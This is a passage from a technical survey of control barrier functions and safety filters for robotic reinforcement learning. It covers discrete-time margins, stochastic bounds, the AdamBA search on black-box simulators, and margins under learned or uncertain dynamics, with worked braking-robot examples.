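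ḣ(xₜ, uₜ) ≥ −α(h(xₜ)) + ν

The extra term ν is the controller margin. An older method computes it from Lipschitz constants, which bound how fast the two sides of the barrier condition can drift apart while the action stays fixed. Breeden and colleagues first improve these bounds and then take a different route, through the second derivative of h. Suppose that ḧ never falls below −M during a step. They choose α(h) = γh/Δt and ν = MΔt/2. After a time τ within the step, h is then at least

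(1 − γτ/Δt) h(xₜ) + (M/2) τ(Δt − τ)

Both terms are non-negative for every τ between 0 and Δt, so the system stays in the protected set at and between samples. The condition remains linear in the action, so a quadratic program can enforce it.

The price is lost space. Near the boundary, the tightened condition no longer lets h fall at all. Breeden and colleagues call the largest h at which this happens the physical margin. For their own method it equals MΔt²/(2γ), which drops by a factor of 100 when the step becomes ten times shorter. With the earlier approaches it drops only by a factor of about ten once the steps are short. They calculated these margins for a wheeled robot that had to avoid an obstacle of radius 10, using constants valid for all states:

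| How the method bounds the change within a step | 0.1 s | 0.01 s | 0.001 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constants, older version | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 420 | 0.010 |
| Lipschitz constants, improved version | 0.54 | 0.054 | 0.0054 |
| Largest change in the barrier condition | 0.53 | 0.053 | 0.0053 |
| Second derivative of h | 0.013 | 0.00013 | 0.0000013 |

The older margin grows exponentially with the time step, so at 0.1 s it is far larger than the obstacle itself. In simulations with 0.1 s steps, the robot turned away from its target under both margins based on Lipschitz constants. Breeden and colleagues then added a second obstacle that left a corridor 0.3 units wide. The robot got through only with the margin based on the second derivative and stopped with the others. They also tried local versions of every margin except the older one based on Lipschitz constants. Local margins consider only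 the states reachable within the next step. They are less cautious but require a maximisation while the system is running.

A tightened condition can also empty the safe action set. Take the braking robot with h = d − 0.5 − v²/8 and let it accelerate at up to 4 m/s² as well. While u is constant, ḧ = −u − u²/4, which is lowest at u = 4, so M = 8. With steps of 0.1 s and γ = 1, ν is 0.4 m/s and the physical margin is 4 cm. At h = 0 the robot would need ḣ ≥ 0.4, but full braking achieves only ḣ = 0. No action qualifies, although holding full braking for the whole step would be safe. The margin is too cautious because it allows for full acceleration even when the robot brakes. For every braking action between −4 and 0, ḧ is at least zero and no margin is necessary. Breeden and colleagues prove that a safe action exists for short enough steps, but they assume that some action always meets the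 original condition with room to spare, and this barrier doesn't satisfy that assumption.

*Control Barrier Functions for Cyber-Physical Systems and Applications to NMPC* (2021) extends the barrier condition to cover discretisation error and combines it with a planner that repeatedly optimises the next stretch of motion. Experiments on a mini-Segway, a small two-wheeled balancing robot, showed that when computing power was limited, the controller had to account for this error to guarantee safety at all times.

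### The safety index in discrete time

For a safety index, Zhao and colleagues define the safe action set by the next value of φ:

φ(xₜ₊₁) ≤ max{φ(xₜ) − η, 0}

If the safety index φ is above η, it has to fall by at least η in the next step. Otherwise it only has to end at or below zero. The constant η is now a decrease per step rather than per second. The algorithm for black-box simulators searches for actions that satisfy this condition, but the index must first guarantee that such actions exist.

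The continuous-time planar rule does not give this guarantee, since it sets η to zero and ignores what happens during a step. For discrete time, Zhao and colleagues fix n = 1, which gives φ = σ + d_min − d − kḋ, and replace the rule with two requirements. The first requirement is that σ must exceed the greatest distance the robot can move toward the obstacle in one step. A robot farther than σ from the d_min line then cannot cross it before the next sample, and if the robot is closer than σ, φ ≤ 0 already requires it to be moving away. For the braking robot with steps of 0.1 s, σ must exceed 0.2 m.

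The second requirement concerns k. When the robot drives straight at the obstacle and brakes at |a|, φ changes at a rate of about v − k|a|. To fall by η₀ within one step, it needs k|a| − v ≥ η₀/Δt. At top speed, and with the smaller of the limits on braking and acceleration, this becomes

(η₀/Δt + v_max)/k ≤ min{−a_min, a_max}

Zhao and colleagues print this inequality without the division by k, as η₀/Δt + v_max ≤ min{−a_min, a_max}. That version cannot be right, because with n = 1 its left-hand side is a speed and its right-hand side is an acceleration. Their proof for a robot approaching the obstacle divides by k, as does a later lemma. The proof for a robot moving away starts from the printed version, and one of its steps fails when k is small. Dividing by k fixes that step.

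Because of the omission, the printed rule can accept an infeasible index. With η₀ = 0.02 m and Δt = 0.1 s, the braking robot's left-hand side is 0.2 + 2 = 2.2 and its limit is 4, so the printed rule accepts every k. But at k = 0.1, one step of full braking at 2 m/s raises φ by 0.14 m, so no safe action exists. The corrected rule requires k ≥ 0.55. At k = 0.55, the same braking step lowers φ by 0.04 m, twice the required amount. For k above 1, the printed rule instead rejects some feasible indices.

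With k = 0.55 and σ = 0.2, the protected set starts 1.8 m from the obstacle at full speed, compared with 1.5 m under the continuous-time rule and 1.0 m for the largest control invariant set. Steps of 0.01 s with the same rate of recovery would reduce the 1.8 m to about 1.62 m.

The filter requires a decrease of η = η₀|cos θ|, where θ is again the angle between the robot's heading and the direction to the obstacle. Because the required decrease is zero when the robot is side-on to the obstacle, a robot outside the protected set could circle it forever. Zhao and colleagues prevent this with an additional routine that makes the robot speed up or turn when |cos θ| is close to zero.

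Two further assumptions limit the rule. At most one obstacle may be near enough for its index to reach zero within a step, so obstacles have to be further apart than in continuous time. The step length also has an upper bound, which depends on the limits on speed, acceleration and turning. Zhao and colleagues describe their assumptions as easy to meet. With steps of 0.1 s, the braking robot meets the bound if its maximum turning rate relative to the obstacle is 1 radian per second, but not if it is 2. With steps of 0.01 s, it meets the bound comfortably in both cases.

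They illustrate the difference between the two conditions with a simulated unicycle, whose actions are its speed and turning rate. The index requires the line along the unicycle's heading to miss a round obstacle, and the nominal policy simply drives forward. Each run started in an unsafe state and lasted 100 steps of 0.01 s. In one run, the filter chose actions as if a step lasted 0.00001 s, which is practically the continuous-time condition, and the index jumped to a large positive value between steps 50 and 60. In the other, the filter used the true step length, and the index fell steadily to below zero.

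Zhao and colleagues attribute the jump to terms of second order in the step length. One toy problem doesn't show how often this happens, but it is evidence against treating 0.01 s as short in general. Yang and colleagues consider that step typical for applying continuous-time filters directly. Whether a step is short enough depends on how much φ̇ or ḣ can change within it, and they can change a lot when a robot turns quickly.

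### Random transitions

So far, the state and action have determined the next state exactly. If each step also adds random noise, bounded noise can be handled like a discretisation error, with a margin for the worst case. Unbounded noise has no worst case. In a minimal example from Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, the next state is the action plus a standard normal random number, and the state has to stay between −1 and 1. Even with the best action, which is always zero, the system leaves the interval with a probability of about 32 percent at every step. After ten steps, the probability that it has left at least once is about 98 percent. More generally, Cosner and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that a system with unbounded noise leaves a bounded set with probability 1 if it runs forever, because a large enough disturbance eventually occurs. No barrier function can then guarantee that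 the set is forward invariant.

What one can still bound is the probability of leaving the protected set within K steps. Suppose that h never exceeds B and that its expected value falls by at most c per step. Define

Wₜ = B − h(xₜ) + c(K − t)

This quantity is non-negative up to step K, and on average it never rises, which makes it a supermartingale. If h becomes negative, Wₜ exceeds B. Ville's inequality states that a non-negative supermartingale ever exceeds a level B with probability at most W₀/B. The chance of leaving the set within K steps is therefore at most

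1 − (h(x₀) − cK)/B

For example, B = 1, h(x₀) = 0.9 and c = 0.001 give a bound of 20 percent for 100 steps. At 900 steps, the bound reaches 100 percent and is useless. If the discrete-time barrier condition holds on average, (1 − γ)ᴷh(x₀) replaces h(x₀) − cK in the bound. With γ = 0.01, the bound for the same 100 steps is 67 percent.

These bounds are loose because they depend only on the average change in h, not the size of the noise. They also require the upper limit B, which an ordinary distance to an obstacle doesn't have. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) notes that earlier work concentrated on bounded barrier values for this reason, and gives a more general condition for constructing suitable supermartingales.

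Cosner, Culbertson and Ames use Freedman's inequality instead. It requires a limit on the variance of each step and on how far h can fall below its expected value, but it does not require B. If the standard deviation in the example is at most 0.02 and the largest unexpected fall is 0.1, the bound for 100 steps drops from 20 to about 0.6 percent. A worst-case analysis with the same numbers could guarantee safety for only eight steps, since nine of the largest falls in a row would use up the margin. They compared their bounds with simulations of a simplified two-legged robot walking around an obstacle, using 5,000 trials per setting. The limit on unexpected falls rules out the normal distribution in the first example, where Ville's inequality would still apply.

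A filter that aims to meet the condition on average has to predict the average of h, which can differ from the value of h at the average next state, by Jensen's inequality. For the disc, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m in each direction lowers the expected h by 0.01, even if it leaves the average position unchanged. The 2023 paper by Cosner and colleagues corrects for this effect and applies the method to a simulated four-legged robot on a narrow path. There the noise represents the difference between the filter's simplified model and the full simulation of the robot.

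## The implicit safe set algorithm for black-box simulators

The discrete-time condition on a safety index limits the value of φ at the next state. Enforcing it is fairly easy with equations for that state, but a reinforcement learning environment is usually a physics simulator with black-box dynamics: it takes a state and an action and returns the next state without exposing any equations. The safe action set is still

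{u in U : φ(f(x, u)) ≤ max{φ(x) − η, 0}}

but f is now a program that one can only run. The half-spaces of continuous-time filters required a coefficient for each component of the action, and the simulator does not supply these coefficients. The filter therefore has no linear constraint for a quadratic program. It can only test one action at a time, by simulating a step, computing φ and restoring the simulator to its earlier state.

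Zhao, He and Liu (2021), in *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning*, built a filter from such tests and called it the implicit safe set algorithm. They call it model-free because it needs no equations, although a simulator is itself a model. Their 2024 paper extends the algorithm to time steps of non-negligible length. The designer first chooses the index with the planar rules, so that every state should have a safe action. While the robot runs, the algorithm tests the policy's action and searches for a replacement only if that action is unsafe. The nearest safe action is then on the boundary of the safe action set, so the algorithm searches for boundary points.

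### Doubling steps and bisection

The search routine, adaptive momentum boundary approximation (AdamBA), starts at the policy's unsafe action and draws n random directions. In each direction it moves outwards in steps that double in length, testing the action after every step. If a step goes beyond the action limits, AdamBA drops the direction. If it reaches a safe action, the boundary must lie between that action and the last unsafe one. AdamBA then repeatedly tests the midpoint and keeps the half with one safe and one unsafe end, until the ends are less than ε apart, and returns the safe end. Every action it returns has therefore tested safe in the simulator. From these, the algorithm picks the one nearest to the policy's action.

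We can follow such a search by hand for the point at (−1, 0), on the edge of the disc of radius 1 m that it has to stay out of. Its action is again its velocity, now with both components between −2 and 2 m/s, and a step lasts 0.1 s. With φ = 1 − ‖q‖ and η = 0, an action is safe if the next position is not inside the disc. This works out as

(u₁ − 10)² + u₂² ≥ 100

but the algorithm has no access to this formula. The policy proposes (1, 1), which would take the point 9 cm into the disc. Suppose that AdamBA draws four directions, with a first step of 0.25 and ε = 0.1.

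| Direction | Tests while doubling | Result | Distance from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | (0.75, 1) and (0.25, 1) unsafe, (−0.75, 1) safe | (0, 1) | 1.00 |
| (−0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, 0.85) and (0.4, 0.55) unsafe, (−0.4, −0.05) safe | (0, 0.25) | 1.25 |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 1.15) and (0.4, 1.45) unsafe, then beyond the limits | none | – |
| (0.6, −0.8) | (1.15, 0.8) and (1.45, 0.4) unsafe, then beyond the limits | none | – |

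In the first row, bisection tests the values −0.25, 0, 0.125 and 0.0625 for the first component. The first two are safe and the others are not, so it stops with the boundary between 0 and 0.0625 and returns (0, 1). The whole search takes 18 tests. The filtered action keeps the sideways motion and removes the motion towards the disc. It is close to the nearest safe action, which is about (0.06, 1.10), at a distance of 0.94 from the unfiltered action.

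The third direction does contain safe actions, at distances between about 1.08 and 1.67 from the start. AdamBA misses them because its third step goes from 0.75 straight to 1.75. Doubling saves tests, but it can jump over a narrow strip of safe actions. (In the printed pseudocode, the step length carries over from one direction to the next. The example resets it.)

### The grid search

If every direction fails, the algorithm enters its second phase, testing a grid that covers the whole action space and refining it until it finds one safe action, the anchor. AdamBA then searches along the line from the policy's action to the anchor. It tests the points one quarter and three quarters of the way along, and the next step goes past the anchor.

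If all of these tests fail, AdamBA restarts from the anchor and moves back towards the policy's action. Its first step lands on the point three quarters of the way along, which is unsafe. The boundary must therefore lie between this point and the anchor, where bisection can find it. Once the algorithm has an anchor, it always returns a safe action.

Suppose AdamBA had drawn only the last two directions in the table and the grid search had then found (−2, −2). On the line to this anchor, (0.25, 0.25) is unsafe and (−1.25, −1.25) is safe. Bisection ends at about (−0.03, −0.03), so the point practically stops. This action is 1.46 away from the proposal, compared with 1.00 for the best result of the first phase. The second phase produces only one candidate, whose quality depends on where the anchor is.

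### The finite-iteration argument

Zhao and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds a safe action after a finite number of tests if one exists. The doubling steps must end because the action space is bounded, and bisection ends because the interval halves each time. The grid search works because, according to their proof, a nonempty safe action set always contains a small hypercube, and a grid with spacing smaller than the hypercube's sides must have a point inside it.

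However, a nonempty set of safe actions may contain only one action. For the braking robot with n = 1, k = 0.5 and η = 0, only full braking meets the continuous-time condition on the boundary at 2 m/s. If the robot can also turn, any turning rate is allowed in this state, but the acceleration must be exactly −4 m/s², so the safe actions form a line segment and no square fits inside it. Grid sampling would find safe actions if the grid included the action limits, but not if all its points lay strictly within them.

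Elsewhere in the paper, Zhao and colleagues exclude safe action sets that are collections of single points. This is not enough, because the proof requires a set with interior, which the line segment lacks. Choosing the smallest valid k, as they advise, makes the problem worse because in continuous time it removes the interior in the worst state. A slightly larger k restores it. With k = 0.55, every acceleration between −4 and −3.64 m/s² is safe at 2 m/s, so a grid with a spacing of 0.3 m/s² must include a safe one.

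A finite search can also take far too long. If the hypercube's sides are a tenth of the range of each action component, the grid needs about 100 points for two components and 10¹² for twelve. At one millisecond per test, 10¹² tests would take more than 30 years.

The proof establishes little about how good the action is. The 2021 paper claims that the algorithm finds a locally optimal action, while the 2024 version of the proposition says only "sub-optimal", which is more accurate. In the example, moving along the boundary from (0, 1) towards (0.06, 1.10) brings the action closer to the proposal, so (0, 1) is not a local optimum. This doesn't affect safety, since the invariance argument needs only an action that meets the condition, but it can reduce task performance. In one navigation task, a policy filtered with 3 directions had a 26 percent lower return than one filtered with 10, and Zhao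 and colleagues found no further improvement beyond 10. They also suggest that the search would find the global optimum as the number of directions goes to infinity, but doubling can still skip the best action if the safe strip around it is narrow.

### The convergence trigger

The discrete-time rule lets a robot that is outside the protected set keep circling an obstacle, because the required decrease η₀|cos θ| is zero during that motion. Suppose d_min = 0.5 m, σ = 0.2 m, and the robot circles 0.4 m from the obstacle. Then φ stays at 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.3. The filter accepts this motion even though the robot remains 0.1 m too close.

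The convergence trigger, which Zhao and colleagues added in 2024, breaks the circle. It acts when φ is positive and |cos θ| is below a threshold. If the robot is moving at less than half its top speed, the trigger samples actions until it finds a safe one that accelerates or brakes at at least half the available limit. At higher speeds, it looks for a safe action that turns the robot enough to change cos θ by at least a fixed amount Δ_min. The threshold is at most Δ_min/2, so the turn brings |cos θ| above it and the condition again requires φ to fall.

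This gives an upper bound on the recovery time. With η₀ = 0.02 m, Δ_min = 0.1, a top speed of 2 m/s, acceleration limits of 4 m/s² and steps of 0.1 s, a step after a turn lowers φ by at least 0.02 · 0.05 = 0.001 m, so the circling robot needs at most 300 such steps. Each may come with up to five steps of speeding up and one turn, so the bound is about 1,800 steps, or three minutes. Actual recovery should be much faster, because |cos θ| usually grows once the robot turns away.

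The proof has two flaws. The first is that v_max divided by the acceleration limit, the time needed to speed up, is in seconds but is used as a number of steps. In the example this would be half a step instead of five. The second is the claim that the robot always reaches half its top speed. If the robot is heading slightly towards the obstacle, the trigger makes it brake, so it can reach that speed only by continuing into reverse.

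In simulation, Zhao and colleagues compared a policy protected by the algorithm and the trigger with an unprotected one. They trained both with proximal policy optimization (PPO) and started them from the same unsafe state in 20 trials. The protected robot returned to the safe set within 100 steps, while the unprotected robot's cost fluctuated. The comparison did not include the algorithm alone, so we can't tell how often the robot would have circled without the trigger.

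### What the guarantee assumes

The algorithm needs a simulator that it can set to the robot's current state, run for a step and reset. This is easy in Safety Gym because the environment is a simulation in the physics engine MuJoCo. The filter tests actions in the same simulator that then carries them out, so its predictions are exact.

A physical robot needs a simulator that matches its motors, its surroundings and the ground under it. For the braking robot with steps of 0.1 s and k = 0.55, a simulator with brakes of 4 m/s² predicts that one step of full braking at 2 m/s lowers φ by 4 cm. If the real brakes achieve only 3 m/s², φ rises by 2 cm instead, and the search does not detect the error.

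The dynamics must also be deterministic. If the same action can lead to different next states, one successful test does not prove that the action is safe. Zhao and colleagues leave random dynamics to future work.

The other assumptions are that obstacles are round and lie on a plane, that acceleration and turning rate are freely attainable, and that at most one obstacle is critical at a time. They come from the planar rules and ensure that a safe action exists. The search works with any index, but if the safe action set is empty, the second phase never stops refining its grid. Zhao and colleagues also applied the algorithm to Doggo, a simulated four-legged robot with 12 action components. They do not show that its legs can produce every combination of acceleration and turning rate at every moment, so the theorem does not cover these results.

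Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, consider control-affine dynamics in which f is completely unknown and no simulator is available. They prove that a controller that sees only the present state cannot guarantee zero violations, even if it knows exactly how its actions affect the system. If it also has a history of states and actions, however short, it can estimate how the state is changing and correct its last action. Their method requires as many independent actions as state variables, so it does not apply to the braking robot, which has two state variables and one action. The corrections may also exceed the action limits, in which case the designer has to protect a smaller set.

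### Computing cost

Zhao and colleagues measured the search on Doggo and on the Point robot, which has one action component for driving and one for turning. The averages below are for 200 searches without parallel computing.

| Robot | Directions | Time per search | First phase succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 3 | 0.023 s | 96.2% |
| Point | 10 | 0.076 s | 100% |
| Doggo | 3 | 0.068 s | 80.2% |
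| Doggo | 10 | 0.228 s | 92.5% |
| Doggo | 20 | 0.461 s | 98.1% |
| Doggo | 100 | 2.190 s | 100% |

The experiments used 10 directions for Point and 20 for Doggo. At ten decisions per second, the Point search would just fit into one step, while the Doggo search would take almost five. Search time also matters in training. If a tenth of the 30,000 steps in each iteration needed a search, Doggo would spend about 23 minutes per iteration on filtering. Around 98 percent of the computing time goes into simulation, so speeding up the search routine would help little without a faster simulator.

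Doggo has six times as many action components as Point but needed only twice as many directions. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the computation required does not necessarily grow exponentially with the number of components. Two robots are weak evidence for this, and the failures in the table suggest that some states are much harder than others. With 3 directions, the first phase failed in 19.8 percent of the Doggo searches. If every search were equally hard and the directions were independent, a single direction would fail 58 percent of the time, and 20 directions would all fail in only about one search in 50,000, but the observed failure rate with 20 directions was 1.9 percent. The failures therefore seem to cluster in states with few safe actions, where the grid search is also slowest.

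Zhao and colleagues also constructed an artificial problem in which half the range of each action component is safe, so with 12 components only one action in 4,096 is safe. They increased the number of directions exponentially and found that the computing time hardly changed when all directions ran in parallel, which requires enough processors for all of them.

### Parallel simulators and learned filters

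Parallel simulation can extend such checks from single steps to whole movements. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025) calculates that 100 threads, each simulating ten times faster than real time, can run 1,000 complete movements of a robot handling objects in the time that one takes in reality. The method uses these simulations to try different possible properties of the environment, whereas AdamBA assumes that the simulator is right and varies the action.

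Tests can also provide a barrier value, not just a yes or no. In *Sim2CBF*, Knoedler, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a backup barrier, so each test simulates one step with a candidate action and then a whole backup manoeuvre. They interpolate linearly between the candidates' barrier values, which turns the search into a quadratic program even though the simulator provides no derivatives. They report that their filter needs far fewer action samples than filters that only sample and check.

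Interpolation can replace most of the 18 tests for the point at the edge of the disc, with standing still as the backup policy. The actions (1, 1), (0, 0) and (0, 2) lead to positions 9.4 cm inside the disc, on its edge and 2.0 cm outside it, respectively. Interpolating between these three values gives (0.10, 1.09) as the nearest safe action, close to the true answer of (0.06, 1.10). But this action would take the point about 4 mm into the disc, because the true boundary is curved and nobody has tested the interpolated action. Knoedler and colleagues therefore blend the result with the backup policy's action, and their safety guarantee relies on this blending.

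Zhao and colleagues suggest replacing the simulator with a faster learned model, as long as the filter accounts for the model's errors. *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (Zhao, He and Liu, 2022) is their own version of this idea and runs the same line search on a statistical model. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a filter on many parallel rollouts of a learned model instead of simulating the real environment in parallel.

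In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) remove both the simulator and the search from the running controller. During training, one neural network learns to estimate the worst future violation that would follow an action if the robot then behaved as safely as possible. A second network learns to change the policy's action as little as possible while keeping this estimate at or below zero. If no action achieves this, it tries to minimize the predicted violation, whereas the grid search of Zhao and colleagues would never end. On a simulated humanoid with 29 degrees of freedom that had to walk without entering a protected region, the filter reached a safety rate of 99.95 percent and kept 97 percent of the unfiltered return. Zhang and colleagues describe the learned safety condition as a practical estimate and not a formal certificate, and no simulator checks the corrected action before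 the robot carries it out.

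## Barrier conditions under learned or uncertain dynamics

A barrier filter's guarantee holds only if its model correctly predicts the effect of each action. For example, the guarantee no longer holds if the model comes from a simulator that overestimates the robot's brakes. The usual remedy is to assume a limit on the model's error and accept only actions that meet the barrier condition even in the worst case within that limit.

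### Subtracting the worst case

Let the true dynamics be ẋ = f̂(x) + ĝ(x)u + e, where f̂ and ĝ come from the model and e is the unknown error. By the chain rule, the error adds ∇h · e to the predicted rate of change of h. If this term is never below −ε, an action certainly meets the barrier condition when

∇h · (f̂ + ĝu) − ε ≥ −α(h)

Only the component of the model error along ∇h affects the barrier condition, so an error that pushes the system along the boundary needs no margin. If the error can lower ḣ by up to ε, a filter with α(h) = ah and no margin guarantees only ḣ ≥ −ah − ε, and h can fall to −ε/a. For example, suppose a point must stay inside a disc and h is its distance from the edge, counted as negative outside. If a = 2 s⁻¹ and the model omits a wind that pushes the point at 0.1 m/s, the point can drift 5 cm out of the disc.

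Now suppose that the braking robot's acceleration can exceed the command by up to 1 m/s², so a command of −4 may produce only −3. With h = d − 0.5 − v²/8, the worst case lowers ḣ by v/4, and the limit on the command becomes

u ≤ 4α(h)/v − 5

instead of 4α(h)/v − 4. If α(h) = 2h and the policy holds its speed at 2 m/s, the filter now intervenes at 2.25 m instead of 2.0 m. On the boundary, however, it demands 5 m/s², which the brakes cannot produce. At full speed the safe action set is empty at every distance below 1.25 m, and an error of 2 m/s² empties it below 1.5 m.

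The designer therefore has to change the barrier as well as the condition. If the error is at most δ, the robot can always brake at 4 − δ or more. The barrier h = d − 0.5 − v²/(2(4 − δ)) then always leaves full braking available. The table gives the result at 2 m/s, again with α(h) = 2h.

| Largest error | Reliable braking | Edge of the protected set | Filter intervenes at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 m/s² | 1.0 m | 2.0 m |
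| 1 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 1.17 m | 2.5 m |
| 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 1.5 m | 3.5 m |
| 3 m/s² | 1 m/s² | 2.5 m | 6.5 m |

With an error of 4 m/s², even full braking might not slow the robot down, so no barrier can protect a moving robot.

Finding a safe action now does not ensure that one will exist later. With the old barrier and an error of 3 m/s², the filter still allows a robot at 2.0 m and 2 m/s to brake at any rate between 3 and 4 m/s², even though the robot may need 2 m to stop and has only 1.5 m. The filter lacks recursive feasibility, which means that if a filter has a solution now and the system follows it, the filter will also have one at every later moment.

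### Errors that grow with the action

The error so far was the same for every command, like an error in f. An error in g multiplies the action. Suppose the robot carries an unknown load and its brakes are up to 25 percent weaker or stronger than the model predicts. While the robot coasts, there is no error. At full braking, the error reaches 1 m/s². The margin now depends on the action that the filter is trying to choose:

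−v − (v/4)u − 0.25 · (v/4)|u| ≥ −α(h)

Each commanded 1 m/s² of braking counts as only 0.75 m/s². If actions had no limits, a strong enough command would overcome any additive error, but not every error in g. Once the possible error in g exceeds 100 percent, the model no longer determines whether the action raises or lowers h, and a stronger command makes the worst case worse.

When the action u has several components, a statistical model typically gives a margin of the form β√(yᵀΣy), where y lists the number 1 and the components of u, Σ describes the uncertainty, and β sets the confidence level. This margin is the length of a vector that depends linearly on u, so the barrier condition is no longer linear. The filter changes from a quadratic program to a second-order cone program, in which a linear expression must be at least as large as such a length. The problem remains convex, and *Probabilistic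 Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reports that solvers are fast enough for real-time use. According to the paper, most earlier learning methods with guarantees either assumed that g was known or required data covering all action directions, which may be dangerous to collect.

### From a Gaussian process to a margin

A bound on the error can come from engineering knowledge or from data. A Gaussian process is a popular choice for data because it predicts both a value and its own uncertainty. The designer chooses a kernel k(z, z′), a function that gives the expected similarity between the unknown function's values at two points. From N measurements y, the process predicts at a new point z the mean and variance

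μ = kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y, σ² = k(z, z) − kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k

Here k is the list of kernel values between z and the measured points, K contains the kernel values among those points, and s² is the variance of the measurement noise.

For example, suppose the unknown function is the shortfall of the robot's brakes at each speed. Before any measurement, its standard deviation is 1 m/s², and the kernel is exp(−Δ²/2) for two speeds that differ by Δ m/s. One noise-free test at 1 m/s gives a shortfall of 0.6 m/s². The predicted shortfall is then 0.59 m/s² at 1.2 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.20, and 0.36 m/s² at the full speed of 2 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.80. With a margin of two standard deviations, the filter must allow for a shortfall of 0.98 m/s² at 1.2 m/s and 1.95 m/s² at full speed, which is more than three times the measured shortfall.

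Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021) use Gaussian-process confidence intervals to add a margin to the barrier condition in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*. They model the dynamics as f + gu + d(x), where the unknown disturbance d does not depend on the action, and train one Gaussian process for each component of d. The intervals μ ± 2σ form a box with 2ⁿ corners for n state variables. The smallest value of ∇h · d over the box occurs at a corner, so the filter only has to compare the corners and remains a quadratic program. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) had already combined Gaussian processes with barriers, but according to Emam and colleagues, its discrete-time filter was a quadratic program only for barriers that are affine in the state.

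Emam and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot on a slope, a chain of five cars and a planar quadcopter. They report no violations on the first two tasks, which they ran with ten random seeds per method. The disturbances were relatively mild. In the car task, the model underestimated the other cars' response to their own commands by 10 percent, but it had the controlled car's response exactly right, so the filter's g contained no error. The filter's optimization program also includes a slack variable that relaxes the barrier condition, with a large penalty, when no action meets it, so the theorem alone does not guarantee the absence of violations they observed.

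### One step or the whole trajectory

An interval of plus or minus two standard deviations has about a 95.5 percent chance of covering the true value, but only for one component at one point. If the errors of three components are independent, the chance that all three intervals hold is only 87 percent. That figure applies to each point separately, and a run of 1,000 steps uses the model at 1,000 points.

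A stronger kind of bound holds for all states and actions at once. With probability 1 − δ, the entire unknown function lies inside the band μ ± βσ, and then the length of the run makes no difference. Castañeda and colleagues use such a bound, so their probability covers the whole trajectory. It requires a known limit η on how complex the unknown function can be, measured by a norm that belongs to the kernel. It also requires a large multiplier:

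β² = 2η² + 300 κ ln³((N + 1)/δ)

where κ measures how much the data can reveal about the function. With 100 data points, δ = 0.01 and κ = 1, β is at least 484. Emam and colleagues use 2. A band of 484 standard deviations is useful only where σ is extremely small, so a filter with a practical multiplier will usually lack this proof.

### Choosing the data to suit the index

In the 2022 version of the implicit safe set algorithm, which runs its search on a Gaussian process instead of a simulator, Zhao and colleagues adapted both the data and the safety index to the needs of the filter. An action counts as safe if an upper bound on the next index is low enough:

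φ(μ(x, u)) + L β σ(x, u) < max{φ(x) − η, 0}

Here μ is the predicted next state, η is again the required decrease per step, and L limits how fast φ can change with the state.

The model needs to be accurate for only one good action in each state. Zhao and colleagues lay a grid over the state space and, at each grid point, look for an action that raises ḋ by more than half of what is achievable in the worst state. They record only this action and its result. The condition again needs a margin so that it also holds between grid points. Here the margin has to cover the change in the next state, the change in φ and the model's uncertainty away from the data, all of which shrink as the grid gets finer. Finally, they choose k large enough for the index to fall despite the margin. The construction assumes that in every state some action can raise ḋ.

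This procedure ended with 2,516 samples and k = 2.54 for a simulated two-joint arm next to a wall. Zhao and colleagues then tested 100 joint velocities at each of many arm positions. They always found a safe action with k = 2.54, but many states had none with k = 0.1. In runs of 2,000 steps, the real index stayed below its upper bound.

Their theorem guarantees that the system stays in the protected set for one more step with probability 1 − δ. If δ is 1 percent, the per-step risks add up to 100 percent after 100 steps, so the sum no longer gives a useful bound. The error bound used for the arm holds for all states and actions simultaneously, so it could support a guarantee for whole trajectories, but the theorem covers only one step.

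The grid would be far too large for Safety Gym, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process there with a deep neural approximation and gave up the guarantee. They fitted the approximation to data from the first million steps of training an unprotected agent with PPO. The filtered agent's cost rate was about 1 percent of unfiltered PPO's on one goal-reaching task and 0.06 percent on one box-pushing task, and its returns were 94 and 88 percent of unfiltered PPO's. These are good results for a learned model, but they depend on a million steps without protection from hazards.

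### Estimating the error while it happens

A disturbance observer avoids learning a function altogether. It compares the robot's measured motion with the motion that the model predicts and attributes the difference to an unknown disturbance. Let w be the braking robot's current acceleration error, so that v̇ = u + w. A simple observer adjusts its estimate ŵ at the rate

L(w − ŵ)

which it can do without knowing w, because w shows up in the measured speed. If w changes by at most 0.5 m/s² per second and L is 10 per second, an initial estimation error of 1 m/s² falls below 0.06 within half a second. The filter can then correct its prediction by ŵ and keep a margin of only 0.06 m/s² instead of 1 m/s².

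In *Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning Using Disturbance-Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2022), Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan combine a disturbance observer with a robust quadratic program and a reinforcement learning policy. They argue that training needs fewer samples and less computation because the method does not have to learn the uncertain dynamics. They compare it with an existing barrier-based method in simulation and leave tests on a real robot to future work. *Disturbance Observer-based Control Barrier Functions with Residual Model Learning* (2024) adds a learned model of the remaining error to the observer.

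An observer works well for a steady slope or wind but less well for an error in g. If the brakes are 25 percent too weak, w is zero while the robot coasts, but it jumps to 1 m/s² when the robot brakes fully. The observer cannot detect this weakness until the robot needs the brakes, and the jump violates the limit on how fast w may change. A large L shortens the delay but amplifies noise in the measured speed.

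### Testing the brakes early

A policy that performs well rarely approaches the boundary of the safe set or brakes hard, so it collects little data on emergency manoeuvres. The learned model is then least certain about the actions that the filter needs most, and the large margin required to cover this uncertainty can leave the filter without a solution near the boundary. Collecting the missing data there would mean trying uncertain actions in dangerous states.

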